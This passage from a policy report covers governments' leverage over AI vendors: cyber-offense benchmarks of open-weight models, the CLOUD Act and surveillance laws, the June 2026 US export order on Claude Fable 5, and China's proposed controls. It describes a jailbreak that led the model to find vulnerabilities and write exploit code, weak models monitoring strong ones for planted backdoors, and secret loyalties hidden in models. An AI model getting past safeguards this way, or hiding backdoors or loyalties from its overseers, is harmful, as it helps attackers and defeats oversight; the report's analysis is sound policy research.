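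The first test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model is told about a vulnerability and must turn it into a working attack. It gets credit for reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, reading and writing memory at will, and finally running any code on the target. This last stage, called arbitrary code execution, amounts to taking over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for such work. But Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20.

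The institutes then gave Kimi K3 a foothold in "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11 and the best American models 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two strongest closed models had completed it six and seven times out of ten.

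These results probably give a fair picture of the gap in July, with some qualifications. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it. The network had no defenders and had a route deliberately built in for the attacker, and there was no penalty for moves that would set off alarms. The testers could run only some of their usual evaluations because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

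The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. According to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, no publicly evaluated model could solve any task in Irregular's hardest suite at the end of 2025. Closed models first solved some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so some months later. Irregular thinks the remaining gap is less about security knowledge than about staying coherent through a long operation and recovering from setbacks.

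Newer open-weight models have already overtaken Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4 score nearly twice as high on Terminal-Bench, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 57 on the Cyber Index to Kimi K3's 41. It is harder to tell whether they have gained on the closed models, which have also improved. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The institute warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jumps. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind, one would have matched those two some time between August and November. The coding scores that Mistral published are not enough to tell whether one did.

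### What a weaker vendor is good for

A backup model that trails the frontier by half a year may be good enough, since a ministry that was content with its model last spring could work with something equally good if it lost access to the newest one. Woodward and Rogoyski think much defensive security work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to patch first, doesn't need a frontier model. Even models far behind the frontier can be useful in a narrow role. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model trained from scratch in Switzerland, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

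Woodward and Rogoyski nevertheless call such a capability "a floor, not parity", since attackers may have something better. A country that has lost access to American models could keep its offices running on Large 4 and still be at a disadvantage against an opponent that uses frontier models.

Checking another vendor's system is more demanding. A weaker model can still do simple checks, such as noticing that an order to surround parliament lacks a required signature. But if the stronger system writes software for the army, the checker has to recognise deliberate flaws that it may be unable to exploit itself. Kimi K3 could not turn any of the 41 browser flaws into a full takeover even when told where they were, which is some reason to doubt that it would recognise a subtler flaw planted by a better model. This is only indirect evidence, because attacking and reviewing software are different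 skills.

A weaker model is more useful for checking a stronger one if people inspect the outputs it flags. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had GPT-3.5 look for deliberate backdoors in code written by the stronger GPT-4. Having people inspect the few programs it rated most suspicious worked better than having them inspect programs at random. A court or parliament with a weaker French model and a few good engineers might therefore be able to check an American system, though it would miss more than with a model as strong as the American one.

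The delay would also matter more if AI sped up its own development, as in Forethought's coup scenarios. A six-month lag could then mean as large a gap in capability as a lag of several years does today. A foreign model that could check the army's systems in January might no longer be able to by June.

For a country guarding against a foreign government, Large 4 and the Chinese open-weight models are already useful alternatives, because they would make a cutoff from American vendors much less damaging. An American legislature that wanted a foreign check on the Pentagon's models would be in a harder position, because every foreign vendor is weaker and those closest in capability are mostly Chinese.

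### Could several countries build a better one together?

Countries that can't afford a frontier developer on their own might share one. In November 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which proposes that countries outside the two leading powers pool resources to develop advanced AI.

The policy writer Anton Leicht has also considered joint models for middle powers, with reservations. Schwab and colleagues summarise Leicht's wider argument as saying that countries without a frontier developer suffer AI's disruptive effects and get few of its gains. That seems a good reason to build one, but Leicht regards the drive for sovereignty as a miscalibrated reflex that could leave these countries on a "permanent periphery", and thinks they would achieve more by governing how AI is used. This is a serious objection to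 spending heavily on a national champion in the hope of catching up, but a weaker objection to a backup, which can be worth its cost even if it never catches up.

Catching up would be very expensive. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI in total, including four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski count about 550,000 chips in a single American data centre, Colossus 2. They also cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a budget that could cover a frontier run this year would cover less than a third of one next year and about a twelfth the year after.

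Staying a fixed distance behind is much cheaper, because better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Large 4's final training run, for example, used four thousand chips for sixty days, or about 5.8 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of five dollars per chip-hour, that comes to $29 million. Salaries, failed experiments and the data centre would add a great deal, but several middle-sized countries could pay for all of it together.

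How fast the partners can move depends on whether they start from scratch. Mistral and the SK Telecom consortium each did their main training run in less than three months, but they already had the staff and chips. New power supplies and cooling take years, and governments would also have to agree on who pays, who hosts the machines and who makes decisions. Enlarging Mistral or Cohere would be quicker, but it would still be a French or Canadian company, and its foreign shareholders might have little say in a crisis.

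Whether a joint project is harder to capture than a national company depends on how its members share control. Suppose that three countries run one, and that each has an independent 0.2 chance of a faction taking over its government, as in the earlier examples. If any two governments can direct the project, the chance that factions control it is:

3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.104, or about 0.10

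That is half the risk of a company that answers to one of these governments. But if the staff and machines are all in one country, and its government can simply seize them, the risk becomes:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.232, or about 0.23

The project is then slightly easier to capture than a national company in the host country, because the other two governments could also misuse it by outvoting the host. If all three governments had to agree and no host could seize anything, the risk of misuse would fall to 0.008. But if each government could then block the service, the chance that at least one captured government could do so would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.49. Giving every member its own copy of the weights would prevent this blocking, but a captured member could then use its copy as it liked.

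The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested an international AI project that would include the United States. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, uses as its example the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Intelsat allocated votes according to investment, and the United States began with a majority. An AI project on those terms might give allies better access and more warning of abuse, but a faction in Washington could still outvote them. If the project also replaced the separate American companies, Davidson and Hadshar's objections to a single Western project would apply to it.

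A joint project among middle powers could have a similar drawback on a smaller scale. If Mistral, Cohere and SK Telecom combined their efforts, customers would get one stronger model instead of three weaker ones, and a secret loyalty planted in it would reach every member country. The partners could reduce this risk by sharing data centres and basic research while separate teams train at least two models. Each model would probably be weaker than a single joint one, but the teams could audit each other's work.

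## What can the CLOUD Act and similar laws force a vendor to hand over?

A ministry that has found good enough vendors in several countries still has to consider who can read what it sends them. The vendor of a hosted model receives the user's prompts and documents, and may store them with the model's answers and a log of who asked what. A government that can order the vendor to hand these over, which lawyers call compelled disclosure, can learn what a ministry or an opposition party is planning without breaking into anyone's computers. The best-known compelled disclosure law that applies abroad is the American CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of 2018.

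### The Microsoft Ireland case

In 2013 the US government served a warrant at Microsoft's headquarters in Washington State for information about an email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft refused to turn over the emails, arguing that American law did not apply to them because they were stored in Ireland, as Howe explains in *Justices officially declare Microsoft email case moot* (2018). A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in July 2016. Some other providers then refused orders for data they kept abroad, even when the crimes and the suspects were American, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress settled the question in March by passing the CLOUD Act. The justices then declared the case moot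 and threw out the appeals court's ruling.

The Justice Department maintains that the CLOUD Act only restored what American law had always meant, while the law firm CMS describes it as extending American powers to data overseas in *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*. Either way, a provider can no longer refuse to hand over data just because they are stored abroad.

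### What the Act requires

The central rule is section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires companies that provide electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Swire points out in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) that control has replaced location as the deciding factor.

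Congress wrote these definitions long before hosted AI models existed. A remote computing service offers the public storage or processing by computer, which seems to fit a hosted model. A system built for one ministry might not count as a service to the public, but investigators could then try an ordinary subpoena, which American courts have long applied to documents companies keep abroad. Section 2713 would not normally cover a vendor's model weights, since they are the vendor's property and not a customer's data. It is less certain whether the section covers a version trained further on a ministry's own documents.

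The Act did not create a new kind of order. Investigators use those in the older Stored Communications Act, whose conditions, set out in the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, depend on what they want:

| Data | Least demanding order the text allows | Must the government tell the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Content held by a communication service for 180 days or less | Warrant | No |
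| Older content, or content held by a remote computing service | Subpoena | Yes, though it can delay the notice |
| Other records, such as detailed usage logs | Court order or warrant | No |
| Name, address, session times and means of payment | Subpoena | No |

To get a warrant, investigators must swear to facts that give a judge probable cause to expect evidence of a particular crime. A court order requires specific facts suggesting that the data are relevant to a criminal investigation. A subpoena needs no judge's approval in advance. The Justice Department has generally obtained warrants for content of any age since 2010, when an appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires them for email. But foreigners abroad may not have that constitutional right. A judge can forbid the provider from telling the customer about an order if, for example, the customer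 might destroy evidence. Justice Department policy limits most of these secrecy orders to a year.

### When a vendor can object

The Act gives a provider fourteen days to ask a court to cancel or narrow a demand for content. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer is not a "United States person" (broadly, a citizen, permanent resident or American company) and does not live in the United States. It must also believe that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States under the Act. The judge then weighs both governments' interests, the penalties the provider might face abroad, the customer's and provider's ties to the United States, and whether investigators could get the data with less trouble. While the judge decides, the provider must preserve the data but usually does not have to hand it over.

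Only Britain and Australia have such agreements in force, as Chavez notes in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (2026), so an American vendor cannot use this objection to protect a French or German ministry. The vendor could still appeal to comity, the courts' older practice of respecting other countries' laws, which the Act left unchanged. CMS knew of no cloud provider that had tested that argument in court.

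The agreements are mainly meant to speed up investigations. British police can send an order straight to an American company instead of asking the American authorities for help, which can take many months. An order must concern a serious crime, target specific people or accounts, be open to independent review and not infringe freedom of speech. British orders may not target Americans. An agreement does not give American courts authority over a British vendor, and American investigators can still use ordinary warrants outside it.

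### Four vendors

An American vendor that keeps a German ministry's prompts on its own servers in Frankfurt must comply with a valid American order, because American courts have authority over the vendor and the vendor controls the data. The answer is less certain if a German subsidiary runs the servers. CMS thinks that a local company with an American parent is still subject to the Act, but the U.S. Department of Justice says that whether the parent has enough control depends on the facts. If engineers in Seattle can log in to the German servers, the parent has control. If only the subsidiary holds the passwords, a court would have to decide what control means. In civil cases, some American courts have required a legal right to obtain documents to find control, while others have required only a practical ability to get them, a test more parent companies would meet.

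If a French vendor has an American subsidiary, investigators can easily serve the subsidiary, but it may have no access to data that its parent stores in France. They can also serve the parent if its own dealings with the United States give an American court authority over it, which depends partly on how actively it has sought American customers. Mistral would probably have to take this risk seriously, because it has an office in California and sells to American customers.

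A Canadian case that CMS describes suggests how a judge might treat such a subsidiary. In April 2024 an Ontario court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French cloud company, to give police account data linked to four internet addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud argued that the subsidiary had no access to the data and that disclosure would break French law. The judge ruled against OVHcloud in September 2025, and the company applied for judicial review. American courts need not follow the decision, but it suggests that a foreign subsidiary cannot always refuse an order on the grounds that its parent holds the data.

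If a French vendor rents servers from an American cloud company, investigators can demand the vendor's data from the cloud company without contacting the vendor. Justice Department guidance from 2017 tells prosecutors to approach the business customer first when this is practical and would not compromise the investigation. The guidance is only advice, though, and a secrecy order could keep both the French vendor and the ministry from learning of a demand. The main legal doubt is whether a court can make a cloud company hand over encrypted files for which it has no key. The Act does not require a provider to decrypt anything, and CMS thinks a court probably could not. Encryption offers less protection while a model is running, because the model normally has to process readable text.

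A French vendor with no American offices, customers or cloud servers is outside the Act for practical purposes. American investigators would have to ask France for help, and French authorities would judge the request under French law. But a successful vendor may find it hard to stay so isolated. CMS writes that a European company selling to customers in the United States "would still be caught". The Justice Department is less firm, saying that the answer depends on the company's contacts there. CMS also cites a paper from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre suggesting that employing American nationals who have access to the data might be enough to bring a company under the Act. That seems the weakest of these arguments, though American prosecutors could put pressure on such employees when they returned to the United States.

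### The conflict with European law

Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a foreign court's order does not by itself permit a company to disclose personal data. The company needs an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, or another ground that the GDPR accepts. If the data are in the EU and no such ground exists, Article 48 can prevent compliance with an American order, according to DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026), an Atlantic Council paper that Microsoft supported. The American vendor in Frankfurt might then have to break either American law or the GDPR.

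GDPR fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, so a vendor has a strong reason to contest the order. An American judge could consider the fine and still insist on disclosure. Article 48 covers only personal data, so it might not protect anything in a plan for closing an embassy. The EU's Data Act has a similar rule for non-personal data that cloud companies hold in the EU.

An agreement between the EU and the United States could remove much of this conflict. Participants in a roundtable described by DFRLab said talks were well advanced before the US administration changed in 2025 but had since frozen. They weren't sure an agreement would solve everything. One called the US-UK agreement heavily used and highly valuable but no "silver bullet", because limits on investigating the other country's nationals had caused more trouble than expected.

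### How often American authorities get the data

On 10 June 2025 Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, testified before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass data from UGAP, the body that buys for French schools and town halls, to the American government without the French authorities' consent. Carniaux said he could not guarantee that under oath, but added that it had never happened, as Heise reports in *Not sovereign*. He also said that no European company had been affected, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*.

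Company figures from the time are consistent with that. According to CMS, Microsoft received 173 law enforcement requests worldwide for business cloud customers' data in the second half of 2024. It gave American authorities content belonging to five non-American customers who stored their data outside the United States, none of them in the EU or the neighbouring EFTA countries. Amazon reports that since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that AWS business or government customers stored abroad.

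Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 discloses that it handed over a European customer's content, according to Chavez, so the company can no longer say that this has never happened. One case in six months is very few, and companies do contest demands. Google, for example, went to a federal appeals court over secrecy orders covering its business customers' data. But the companies' reports count sealed orders without describing them, and American law lets companies publish the number of national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay.

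CMS concludes that the Act is no cause for alarm, because demands are rare, require a legal process and can be challenged. Prosecutors also need approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs before they seek data held abroad. These are good reasons to doubt that American police routinely read European companies' files. They are less reassuring about a faction, which could drop the department's approval requirements and its advice to seek data from the customer first. Bypassing judges would be harder. But a judge normally hears only the government's side before issuing a warrant, and a faction that had accused its opponents of crimes might produce enough evidence to get one.

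### Section 702 and Executive Order 12333

The CLOUD Act is about criminal investigations. A foreign ministry has more reason to worry about Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies compel a provider to secretly help monitor foreigners outside the United States. The agencies don't have to suspect a crime, and a special court approves the general rules once a year, not each target. The programme collects the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

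Congress let Section 702 lapse at the end of 12 June 2026. Members had long disagreed about whether police should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. A compromise seemed possible until President Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence (DNI). Democrats refused to renew the law while he was the president's choice, fearing that he would use the intelligence agencies against opponents. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, said, "We don't need a weaponized DNI."

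The surveillance continued despite the lapse, because the law allows collection until the court's existing approvals expire. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for privacy reforms, dates the current approvals to 17 March 2026, so they last until March 2027. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day. Yahoo refused an order during a similar gap in 2008, and the court made it comply. On 9 July Chavez described the law as still lapsed. Without a renewal, the court could not approve another year of collection.

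Agencies can also collect data themselves, for instance by tapping networks abroad, under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. They do not need a provider's help, so there may be no company in a position to object. The French vendor with no American presence is therefore still exposed to American spying, even though it is outside the CLOUD Act. A 2022 order by President Biden set up a review court and requires American surveillance to be necessary and proportionate. Chavez points out that a later president could repeal the order, and wants Congress to put its safeguards into law.

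### Other countries have similar powers

The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has more than sixty members and requires them to have laws that can make companies in their territory disclose data they control, with no exception for data stored abroad. The US Justice Department lists France, Denmark and Ireland among the countries that claim this power. Since 18 August 2026 the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has also let police in one member state send orders directly to providers, including foreign ones that offer services in the EU.

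British powers go further in some respects. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue an interception warrant with the approval of a judicial commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) and can serve it on a company abroad. Ministers can also secretly order a company to maintain the technical ability to comply, which may include removing encryption the company has applied. In early 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple such an order over encrypted iCloud data, and Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from Britain. The CLOUD Act contains no comparable power to make a company change its product.

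China's 2017 National Intelligence Law is broader and vaguer than the American and British laws. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Other articles require the agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights, but the law does not require a judge to approve each request or give companies a procedure for contesting one. Lawyers working for the telecoms company Huawei argued in 2018 that Chinese law did not let the state make Huawei plant back doors, and that it did not govern Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Critics replied that a Chinese company could hardly refuse its own government, whatever the text means. The critics have the better argument when the demand comes from a faction, because legal rights give a company little protection if it cannot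 safely go to court.

This law is a strong reason not to send secret documents to a service hosted by a Chinese vendor. It matters much less to a ministry that runs Kimi K3 entirely on its own computers, because Moonshot then holds none of the ministry's prompts.

### What a faction could do with these powers

A faction would find compelled disclosure most useful for surveillance. People often use an AI system to work through plans and doubts they haven't yet shared with colleagues, so their prompts may reveal more than their emails. The faction could learn which officials were looking for legal grounds to refuse an order, or which members of parliament were drafting an impeachment motion.

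Spreading vendors across countries can raise the risk of a leak, as the earlier example with invented numbers showed. A ministry guarding against a foreign government can limit this risk by sending each vendor only the documents that vendor needs.

People who fear their own government may be safer with a foreign vendor. A faction controlling the French government could order a French vendor to hand over an opposition party's prompts. If the party used an American vendor, the Stored Communications Act would generally bar the vendor from giving the prompts directly to a foreign government. French investigators would have to ask the American authorities for help, and the request might go before an American judge. A British party would have less protection, because Britain's agreement with the United States lifts that bar for orders that meet its conditions. The American government can declare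 the agreement inapplicable to an order that abuses it, but only if someone notices the abuse. In both cases, using an American vendor would also expose the party's plans to the American government.

An American opposition group might escape the CLOUD Act by using a French vendor with no American presence. Its messages would still travel over networks that American agencies can tap. American law forbids the agencies to deliberately target Americans this way without a court order, but a faction might ignore that law.

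The CLOUD Act obliges companies to preserve, back up or disclose information, but officials would need another legal power to retrain a model, redirect it or switch it off. In 2016 the FBI tried to use the All Writs Act of 1789 to make Apple write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. It dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so the courts never settled whether it could force Apple to write the software. To cut off foreign users, the US government relies mainly on sanctions and export controls.

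## Can a government cut off foreign users of its country's models?

A government can cut off foreign users if the vendor runs the model for them and must obey that government. A cutoff is an order or decision that ends a user's access to a model, its updates or the services it needs. The United States can do this mainly through export controls and sanctions. Export controls require a licence before goods, software or technology go to certain places, people or uses. Sanctions forbid Americans to do business with people or organisations that the government names. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar every foreigner from two of the most capable models then available.

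### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending software against hackers. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that might help an attacker.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An American official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).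 The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. Older Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, kept working.

Switching off a hosted model can also break tools that customers have built on it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that sales software and coding tools might be sending requests to Fable 5 automatically, especially if they always adopt the vendor's newest model. A ministry with such tools might not learn that it depended on Fable 5 until something stopped working.

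### The dispute over the jailbreak

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency both raised concerns.

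Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Before the launch, the company and outside testers, including the American government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic said the Amazon technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic then tried the tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code.

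If those tests are right, the order denied hackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. But the tests come from the company that had the most to lose, and the government has not published its own evidence. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the order.

Outsiders also disagreed about the motive. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* that some saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from "extreme national-security hawkery". The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus blamed Anthropic for giving the government its argument by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. Foreign customers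 could not determine the motive. A faction that wanted to cut them off could also cite a security flaw, and they would find it just as hard to tell whether the flaw was the real reason.

### How the order ended

On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, after eighteen days, it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

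Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. He wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

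The order therefore gave Washington more influence over models that Anthropic had not yet released. Safety testing is a reasonable request, but a faction could use the same threat to ask for much more. Foreign governments whose users lost access had no part in the settlement.

In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners because the government asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said this was not quite the process the company thought optimal. A request may be more useful to a government than an order, because there is no order to challenge in court and foreign users who never had the model cannot complain of losing it.

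### Deemed exports and the missing legal explanation

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict American technology by destination, purpose or type of user, including by nationality. Sharing technology can count as an export even if the technology never crosses a border. If a laboratory in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer who works there, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. If a company in France shows controlled American technology to a Brazilian employee, that is a deemed reexport.

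This is why Anthropic could not simply block foreign internet addresses. An address shows roughly where a user is, but not whether someone in Boston is Canadian or American. The ordinary rules do not count foreigners with permanent residence in the United States as foreign persons for this purpose, but the order, as Anthropic described it, covered "any foreign national".

Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department does not appear to have published the letter, and Anthropic said it gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had heard the evidence only verbally. Baran reports that the department was worried about diversion, meaning technology reaching people who are not supposed to have it. Baran also quotes the letter of 30 June, which ended the licence requirement for any "deemed export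 or deemed reexport" of the models.

It is still unclear what Anthropic was exporting, since the weights of a hosted model stay with the vendor. In opinions from 2009 onwards, the department had told cloud companies that letting a foreigner use software or computing power on their servers was generally not an export of the software. In June it presumably treated either the use of the models or their answers as an export. If it can do this whenever it likes, it can do the same to any AI service run by an American company.

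Anthropic negotiated, and a court challenge might have been harder than its case against the Pentagon. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the usual law on judicial review of government agencies, so a company would probably have to rely on constitutional claims or argue that the department had exceeded its powers. Chavez points out that existing rules also let the department revoke a licence without notice.

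Deemed exports also matter to a country guarding against its own rulers. Many of the people who build and test American models are foreign. A faction could use an order covering deemed exports to keep these employees away from a model without firing them, and some of them might be the people most likely to discover a secret loyalty in it. The order of 12 June also cut off American courts, newspapers and opposition politicians from Fable 5, although export controls are not meant to restrict citizens at home. That side effect was a disadvantage for the government that issued the order. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider checking the nationality of their AI users. If vendors build such checks, the next order could cut off only foreigners, and fewer Americans would have a reason to object.

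### The G7 and "trusted partners"

Some European lawmakers described the US government's power to cut off access as a "kill switch". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, used the same term in June when she presented proposed rules that would favour European providers for sensitive public work.

Leaders of some G7 countries looked for a quicker remedy. According to Chavez, they reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel through which vetted allies and companies could get their access back. EU officials later made a similar request. The order's withdrawal on 30 June removed the immediate need, and the talks do not seem to have produced a formal scheme by December 2026. The allies regained ordinary commercial access, which Lutnick had said he could restrict again.

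Chavez takes the talks as evidence that allies want secure access to American AI more than they want to leave it. He would like Washington to promise notice, narrow restrictions and continued service for essential systems. Such promises would help against a clumsy or hasty order by a lawful government, which may be the most likely danger, but they would help less against a faction. If Washington kept a list of trusted partners, a president could remove a country that had offended him. Chavez acknowledges that a later president could revoke such promises, like Biden's safeguards on surveillance, unless Congress made them law.

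### Sanctions and the prosecutor's email

Sanctions can be much narrower. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the Treasury can block named people or organisations. American companies must then stop doing business with them.

The best-known example in technology involves Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned him in February 2025, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. That May, news reports said that Khan had lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted for the court.

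Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court, not the company, had decided to disconnect Khan, but later corrected this testimony as inaccurate. By then, Chavez writes, reporting had indicated that Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose all service. How free the court was to choose is still disputed. Someone at the court may well have closed the account, as Microsoft first said, but under a threat that left little alternative. It is also unclear whether American law required Microsoft to threaten to cut off the whole court, since Washington had sanctioned Khan and not the institution. A cautious company might do so anyway, because any service it provides to an organisation may also benefit the sanctioned person inside it.

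The case concerned email, but an American vendor that hosts an AI model for a ministry would have the same problem if the US government sanctioned the minister. Sanctioning individuals could suit a faction better than an order against all foreigners, because it could punish one judge or party leader abroad without disturbing American users and leave the person's own institution to carry out the cutoff.

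Sometimes the threat of a cutoff is enough to harm a foreign company. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to cut the Swiss bank MBaer off from the American financial system. The next day the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never made the measure final. MBaer was already in serious trouble in Switzerland, so the proposal was not the only cause of its collapse, but the speed of the collapse suggests that a foreign user of AI models might have little time to respond to a similar threat.

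### China's Announcement No. 48

China is preparing its own controls, which would affect foreign users differently from the American order. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. The commerce ministry's text (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November.

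The thresholds for large models are in an annex, which 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, summarises for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. The core technology of a model is restricted, meaning that its export needs a licence, if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in California's law
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
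- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world

Models trained on what China calls "important data" are also restricted, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive national information, may not leave the country at all. Separate limits apply to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), chip designs and clusters of more than ten thousand accelerators.

Several well-known models cross the line. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The consequences depend less on a model's size, though, than on how it reaches the foreign user. The commerce ministry's spokesperson explained the distinctions on the day of the announcement:

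| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| On the Chinese vendor's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| On a foreign customer's computers, under a private agreement | Ordinary licence |

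The American order of 12 June stopped foreigners from using hosted models, which the Chinese proposal would not restrict. Beijing is mainly concerned with the technology itself leaving the country. A ministry abroad that already has the published weights of Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro is therefore safe from these controls. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, as 荣 notes, so its vendor could not rely on the exemption for public technology and would need a licence to install it in a ministry's data centre abroad.

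Access to future models is less certain. The ministry says an automatic licence should let companies export almost as soon as they file, but officials could make the licence less automatic if they wanted to stop a release. The government also has the power to restrict hosted models, even though it currently exempts them. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly restricting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A country that plans to fall back on Chinese open-weight models should keep its own copies of the current ones and not count on getting the next generation.

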